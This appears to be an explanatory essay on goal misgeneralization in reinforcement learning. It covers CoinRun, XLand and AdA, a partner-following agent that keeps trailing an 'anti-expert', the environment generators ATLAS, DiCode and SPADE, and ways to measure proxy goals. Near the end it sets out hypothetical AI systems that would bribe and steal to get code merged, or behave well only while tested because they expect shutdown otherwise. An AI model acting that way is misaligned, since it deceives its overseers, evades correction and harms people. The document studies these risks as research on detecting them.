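A reward of 10 at the end of a CoinRun level fits both "get the coin" and "go to the end". The instruction "get the coin" specifies one of these tasks, so describing a task in words should leave fewer possible interpretations than rewarding it.

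The extra information in an instruction could plausibly help, but only if it separates the goal from the proxy and the agent understands it. If an agent hears "get the coin" only in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, it can learn that the phrase means "run right". To avoid this, the agent must have learned what "coin" refers to from other tasks or from a language model trained on a lot of text, and that earlier learning then makes up for the missing reward.

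Starace's definition of goal misgeneralization suggests testing for it by instructing the agent to do one task in a new setting and measuring its success at that task and at others. An agent told to get the coin is still pursuing the wrong goal if it reaches the wall much more often than the coin.

Words can also be ambiguous. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* examines cases where a teacher refers to an object by its features and the learner misunderstands which features matter. In Maze II, "go to the yellow line" would not tell an agent whether to prefer a yellow gem or a red line. The paper borrows two remedies from cognitive science. The teacher chooses instructions that are harder to misread, and the learner reasons about the teacher's likely preferences. The teacher can rule out a misreading only after thinking of it, so a proxy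 that nobody has noticed remains a problem.

A language model could also supply the reward itself, the idea behind *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). The missing information then comes from the model's prediction of what the designer would want. If that prediction is wrong on an unusual level, training will reinforce the mistake.

### Letting the agent change the world

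Participants in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers suggested giving agents "superpowers" during some of their training, such as moving the coin, walking through walls or rewriting any cell of a gridworld. Training would also encourage the agent to try situations where it was unsure of the reward. An agent that had trained on yellow coins might create a yellow line and get nothing, then create a red coin and get a reward. ACCEL's unrestricted edits also produce levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, but they do so through random changes, while this agent would be guided by its uncertainty.

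Suppose a CoinRun agent normally reaches the coin after 200 steps, for a discounted return of about 8.2. If it can move the coin next to itself and touch it after 5 steps, its return rises to about 9.95. Moving the right-hand wall closer without the coin would bring no reward. If the agent tried both, it would learn that the reward comes from the coin rather than the wall.

The proposal includes an experiment but no results. It also depends on a reward function that works in any situation the agent creates. It therefore addresses the case where the generator never separates the goal from the proxy, but not the case where the designer can't say what to reward. Its proponents were more hopeful about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent could alter the imagined world instead of the real one, but the designer would need a way to score imagined situations correctly.

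One of several objections from commenters was that a designer could apply the same changes at random and present the agent with the resulting levels, which might be less efficient but not fundamentally different. The proponents partly agreed for agents without a world model, but expected that letting the agent find its own difficult cases would scale better.

Another commenter warned that an agent that can teleport to the coin will do so and never learn to navigate. Withholding the powers in most episodes would address this, because the agent would need ordinary skills in those episodes. But it might then learn two rules, bringing the coin closer when it had the powers and running to the right-hand end when it did not. Both rules would earn full reward in ordinary levels. The proponents hoped that a single goal would be simpler to learn than two rules.

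Critics also questioned whether the approach would work with learned world models, since it is unclear which part of a network one would have to change to "move the coin". The proponents suggested pushing the model's internal state in random directions and letting the agent discover the effects. Another objection was that good behaviour with a few easily programmed powers may not carry over to an agent whose abilities go far beyond them.

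## What the results imply for open-ended training

CoinRun's generator changes the route to the coin but never the goal, so an agent can earn full reward without learning what the goal is. Open-ended training, which gives an agent a stream of automatically generated tasks with no fixed end, usually changes the goal too. An agent that has to stand next to a cube in one episode and hide from an opponent in the next can't succeed by always running to the right. Varying the goal therefore rules out many, but not all, of the proxies that agents learned in Procgen games.

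### Varying the goal as well as the world

DeepMind's XLand is the best-known early example of open-ended training. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each XLand task has a generated 3D world, a game and sometimes other players. A player's goal is a set of conditions, such as one object being next to another, and it earns reward when all of them hold. The agent receives this goal as an input alongside its view of the world. A commenter on the forum post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* points out that the goal is not given in words.

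Technotrends' *Toward General AI* reports that the training covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, with 200 billion steps per agent, a thousand times as many as in the original CoinRun experiment. DeepMind (2021) generated the tasks dynamically and filtered them by difficulty to suit the agent's current skill. Each new generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

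The successor, Adaptive Agent (AdA), had to work out the rules of its world as well. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes XLand 2.0, which adds "production rules" that govern how objects change. A task can hide some or all of these rules from the agent. AdA may get several trials at the same task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment in the first trial and use what it learned in the next.

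Suppose a room contains a ball and a cube, and each is the target in half the tasks. An agent that always goes to the ball gets no reward in the other half, so α is 0.5 for that proxy, even if nobody has thought of the proxy. With ten equally likely targets, an agent that always goes to the same one succeeds about 10% of the time. The same reasoning applies to an agent that always goes in one direction or to one place. If the generator chooses the goal independently of the world, it produces these distinguishing levels without the designer having to look for them.

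When Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generated small mazes and tasks independently in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. The mazes could contain keys, balls, squares and doors, and a task might involve opening a red door in a maze without doors. When tasks could mention only objects present in the maze, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable.

That second approach links the goal to the world again, because an agent can infer something about its task from the objects present. Keeping only the solvable pairs of goal and world has the same effect, however the generator produced them. One version of the researchers' method starts with one-step tasks in single rooms that contain one object. An agent could complete most of the solvable tasks by walking up to the object and picking it up, without using the task description. This shortcut stops working once the method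 adds more objects, so in this case making the levels more complex removes the proxy.

### Correlations that survive

A proxy can survive if some feature is the same in every task, however much the rest varies. The table gives four examples.

| What stays the same in training | Proxy that earns full or nearly full reward | Test that separates it from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| other players always know what to do | copy the other player | a player that does the wrong thing |
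| something useful for earning reward stays useful all episode | keep collecting it | longer episodes |
| the world resets after each trial | experiment without regard to damage | one trial in which damage is permanent |
| every ball named as a target is yellow | go to the yellow object | balls of other colours |

Agents have learned to copy another player and, in Monster Gridworld, to keep collecting shields. The other two proxies are hypothetical. For example, AdA's repeated trials would let it experiment carelessly with little penalty, but no one appears to have published a test of whether it became careless.

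Giving the agent its goal as an input doesn't remove such proxies, because the agent still has to learn what the input means. Shah and colleagues found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the values of unknown variables and then giving the answer. Ten worked examples followed, each with two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked for the value of 6 before answering.

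The task description was correct, but all ten examples also fit the rule "ask at least one question before answering". The model learned this rule from its prompt rather than from rewards, so the case is only an analogy for XLand. But it shows that a system can be told its goal and still follow a pattern that its examples shared.

A difficulty filter can also preserve a proxy goal by excluding tasks as too hard when pursuing the proxy earns no reward in them. Imitation between generations could have a similar effect, since an agent that copies the best player of the previous generation may copy its proxy goals along with its skills.

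Tests on new tasks would not necessarily reveal goal misgeneralization. The XLand agents succeeded on a wide range of held-out tasks, and the researchers report that the agents failed completely on only a small percentage, which they describe as humanly impossible. But XLand generated those tasks too, so, like new CoinRun levels, they shared every feature that the generator never varied.

### The agent that followed its partner

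The clearest case of a proxy persisting in a varied 3D world is MEDAL-ADR, an agent that Shah and colleagues tested with a misleading partner. Another DeepMind team had built it to study cultural transmission, in which one agent learns a skill by watching another.

The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, with a penalty for each sphere visited out of order. In some training episodes, it had a partner bot that knew the order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order, so it could continue alone after the bot disappeared.

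An agent that follows a reliable partner avoids the mistakes it would make by trial and error. With five spheres, an agent without a partner could try the remaining spheres one at a time until it found the next correct one. It would make an average of two mistakes before finding the first sphere, then 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the next three, or five mistakes in all.

Training varied the obstacles, the order of the spheres and whether the partner was present, but the partner was always reliable. Every training episode therefore fitted the rule "follow the partner if there is one, and otherwise repeat the order you remember", so α was zero for that proxy.

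For the test, Shah and colleagues stopped the partner from disappearing and paired the agent with three kinds of bot: one that knew the order of the spheres, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each bot in generated 32-by-32-metre worlds with five spheres. The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below a policy that acts at random.

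The agent could see the penalties, so in principle it could have noticed that the partner was wrong and started exploring. But following a partner had never led to a penalty in training, so the agent had no reason to learn what to do if it did. AdA's design has the same limit, because repeated trials reward an agent for adapting to whatever varies between tasks, but not for checking assumptions that hold in every training task.

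The agent may have been especially likely to learn to follow its partner as a proxy because its network was also trained to predict the partner's relative position. The agent received no reward for following, but the prediction objective gave it a ready-made representation of where the partner was. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, encoding the dish in extra input channels made agents more likely to pursue it, and the prediction objective could have had a similar effect. Shah and colleagues did not test an agent trained without that objective.

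### Environments designed by programs and language models

Recent systems can vary much more than the position of a coin. Three of them show what current methods select for:

| System | What it generates | How it selects | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (November 2025) | mazes together with tasks | estimated regret | share of problems solved |
| Dreaming in Code, or DiCode (February 2026) | levels of the survival game Craftax, written as code | learnability | return and success at particular achievements |
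| SPADE (August 2026) | text-based games and tool-use tasks, written as code | regret and win rate | scores on outside benchmarks |

None of these results shows which goal an agent pursued when it failed.

ATLAS, the method from *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, applies PLR⊥ and ACCEL to pairs of mazes and tasks. It describes each task as a reward machine, a diagram of steps that a program can follow. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine starts in one state, moves to another when the agent faces a ball, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then faces a red square. Every maze therefore has a definite reward, unlike the test mazes of Maze II.

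ATLAS can also edit the task without changing the maze. If an agent always goes to the ball, changing "ball" to "key" in a maze that contains both produces a distinguishing level. The search depends on its estimate of regret, which may not rise for a key that the agent has never reached. The edits are limited to properties that can be specified in a task, such as an object's type and colour.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested their agents on 150 hand-designed problems as well as generated ones. One hand-designed problem comes close to testing the agent's goal: the agent has to face a square, but unlocking the door to one of the squares makes the problem unsolvable. An agent that fails may have gone for the wrong square or got lost, and a solve rate doesn't distinguish the two.

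*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, a method in which a language model writes Python code that sets a level's layout, the agent's starting equipment, some of the game's rules and the goal, which the agent receives as a list of achievements. Training on these levels raised the agent's average return in unseen Craftax worlds to 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. When the language model could choose only the goals and not change the worlds, the average return was 42.82. Changing goals alone therefore did little for the agent's skill, though these returns don't show whether it affected the agent's reliance on proxies.

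The DiCode researchers encountered a problem that resembles goal misgeneralization. Craftax gives rewards for simple achievements such as collecting resources, and agents pursued those achievements instead of the generated level's goal. The language model could not use the success rate to distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring.

The researchers solved this by giving agents a bonus for reaching the goal. The bonus was at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game, so reaching the goal was worthwhile even though it ended the episode. The agents had not misgeneralized, because the reward function did reward simple achievements. But the success rate is just as ambiguous when an agent has misgeneralized and pursues a proxy goal, and a larger bonus has no effect on an agent that never reaches the goal and so never receives it.

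In *SPADE*, one language model both writes the environments and learns to solve them. The regret estimate, which compares the model's results with and without a hint, makes up only part of the designer's reward:

designer's reward = 0.4 × (scaled regret) + 0.6 × (difficulty score)

The difficulty score is highest when the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint, and falls steadily outside that range. In an environment where the model always pursues a proxy without the hint but succeeds with it, the regret term is worth at most 0.4, and the difficulty term is worth nothing if the score falls to zero at a win rate of zero. An environment that the model wins half the time is worth 0.6 even if the hint makes no difference. The designer would then earn more from this environment than from the one that exposes the proxy.

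SPADE's designer also writes the reward functions. Automatic checks confirm that the code runs and, for tool-use tasks, that some tool can satisfy each success criterion, but they do not establish that the reward matches the instructions. Any mistake matters more here than under random sampling, because selecting for regret can amplify it.

Writing environments as code doesn't guarantee variety either. SPADE normally gives the designer documents from a large text corpus to base its environments on. Without them, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the effective number of distinct environments per environment generated fell from 0.68 to 0.04. Even the higher figure measures overall differences between environments, not variation in the particular features that allow a proxy goal to persist.

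### Would more capable systems make the problem better or worse?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to work better as AI systems become more capable. A more capable system, used as the adversary, should be better at finding or constructing the rare situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal. Training on those situations would then correct the agent.

There is some evidence that stronger models design better training. In DiCode, the agent's average return was 48.55 with a language model of 235 billion parameters, 45.88 with one of 80 billion, and 44.38 with one of 30 billion. In SPADE, the hint-based regret estimate stayed positive throughout training only for the largest of three models.

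These comparisons measure skill, however, and greater skill does not show that the designers exposed more proxy goals. Even an adversary that can build any environment must identify which ones expose the wrong goal. ACCEL failed to do this in Keys and Chests when its regret estimates were poor.

A designer may also share the agent's mistakes, particularly if both are the same model, as in SPADE. If the model misunderstands the purpose of a type of task, the misunderstanding could affect the instructions, the hint and the reward function. The agent would then succeed by the designer's standard, and the estimated regret would be low. Outside documents could help by introducing situations the model would not have produced on its own, although SPADE's experiments did not test this.

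Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarize a more pessimistic view from Ngo and colleagues (2024), who warn that making a system's skills more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could lead to worse outcomes, because the system would apply its greater skills to the wrong goal. The partner-following agent is a small example, since its skill at getting around obstacles let it keep up with the anti-expert.

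Greater skill can also make a harmless proxy harmful. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that programmers train to write code, but that learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. While its abilities are limited, it gets the most clicks by writing useful code. Once it is capable enough, it might steal money and bribe people to click. The researchers call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

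Under the formal definition, the same tasks would distinguish the two goals from the start, because the best possible way of getting clicks was always a bad way of writing software. But the system could not carry out that plan early in training, so having the wrong goal did not reduce its reward, and an adversary looking for regret would have found none. Open-ended training may eventually give an agent the skills that make the two goals lead to different behavior, and it would then have to include situations that test how the agent uses those skills.

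An agent that can recognize when people are testing it would be even harder to correct. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. Such a system would have zero regret on every training level, however capable the adversary choosing the levels. The maze experiments did not examine anything like this, but the possibility means that a better search for levels would not be enough on its own.

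The optimistic argument concerns training that finds and corrects proxies, and the pessimistic one concerns training that builds skill without doing so, so the two are compatible. The systems that currently generate the most varied environments are closer to the second kind. DiCode and SPADE mostly favour tasks of medium difficulty, which is a sensible way to build skill but gives little weight to tasks in which an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal. Varying the goals provides some protection, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

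### What developers could measure

The share of distinguishing levels is measurable for any proxy that someone can name. A developer could estimate it in four steps:

1. Write the proxy as a reward function, such as a reward for staying close to the partner.
2. Train or script an agent that is good at earning this reward.
3. Run it on a random sample of training levels and record its return under both the proxy and the intended goal.
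4. Count the levels in which it does about as well as possible on the proxy but falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount.

The measured share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may be too low, because an agent that pursues the proxy differently might fail in levels where this one succeeded by luck. A sample can also miss distinguishing levels if they are rare. If a sample of n levels contains none, the true share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 1% therefore takes about 300 levels with no distinguishing ones among them, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Sampling that many levels is feasible in a small game.

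When an adversary or a language model chooses the levels, the developer would have to count distinguishing levels among those the agent trains on, not just in a sample from the original generator. The developer would also have to repeat the count during training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. A falling count could mean that the agent has learned the intended goal, or that the filter is discarding distinguishing levels as too hard.

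A separate set of tests, in which the intended goal conflicts with the proxy, could show which one an agent has learned to pursue. The developer would record whether the agent achieved the goal, the proxy or neither. A success rate counts the last two outcomes together as failures, although achieving the proxy suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal, and achieving neither suggests that it lacks skill. For an agent that receives its goal as an input, the simplest test is to keep the world the same and change only the goal. If the agent does the same thing both times, it is not using the input.

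With 100 runs per test, the margin of error on a proportion is up to about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference in one agent. To establish what the training procedure usually produces, the developer would need to test several agents trained from different random seeds, which may be too expensive for a large model.

These measurements cover only proxies that someone has thought of. To estimate how common the problem is more generally, Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of the features that are constant in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary in a test. Environments written as code suit this well because a program can change one feature at a time without changing the goal or the reward function. If 3 out of 50 such changes made an agent pursue a different goal, the estimate would be 6% for that list of features. Shah and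 colleagues also propose studying how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Repeating the same tests on larger models would show whether greater skill makes it more or less common.
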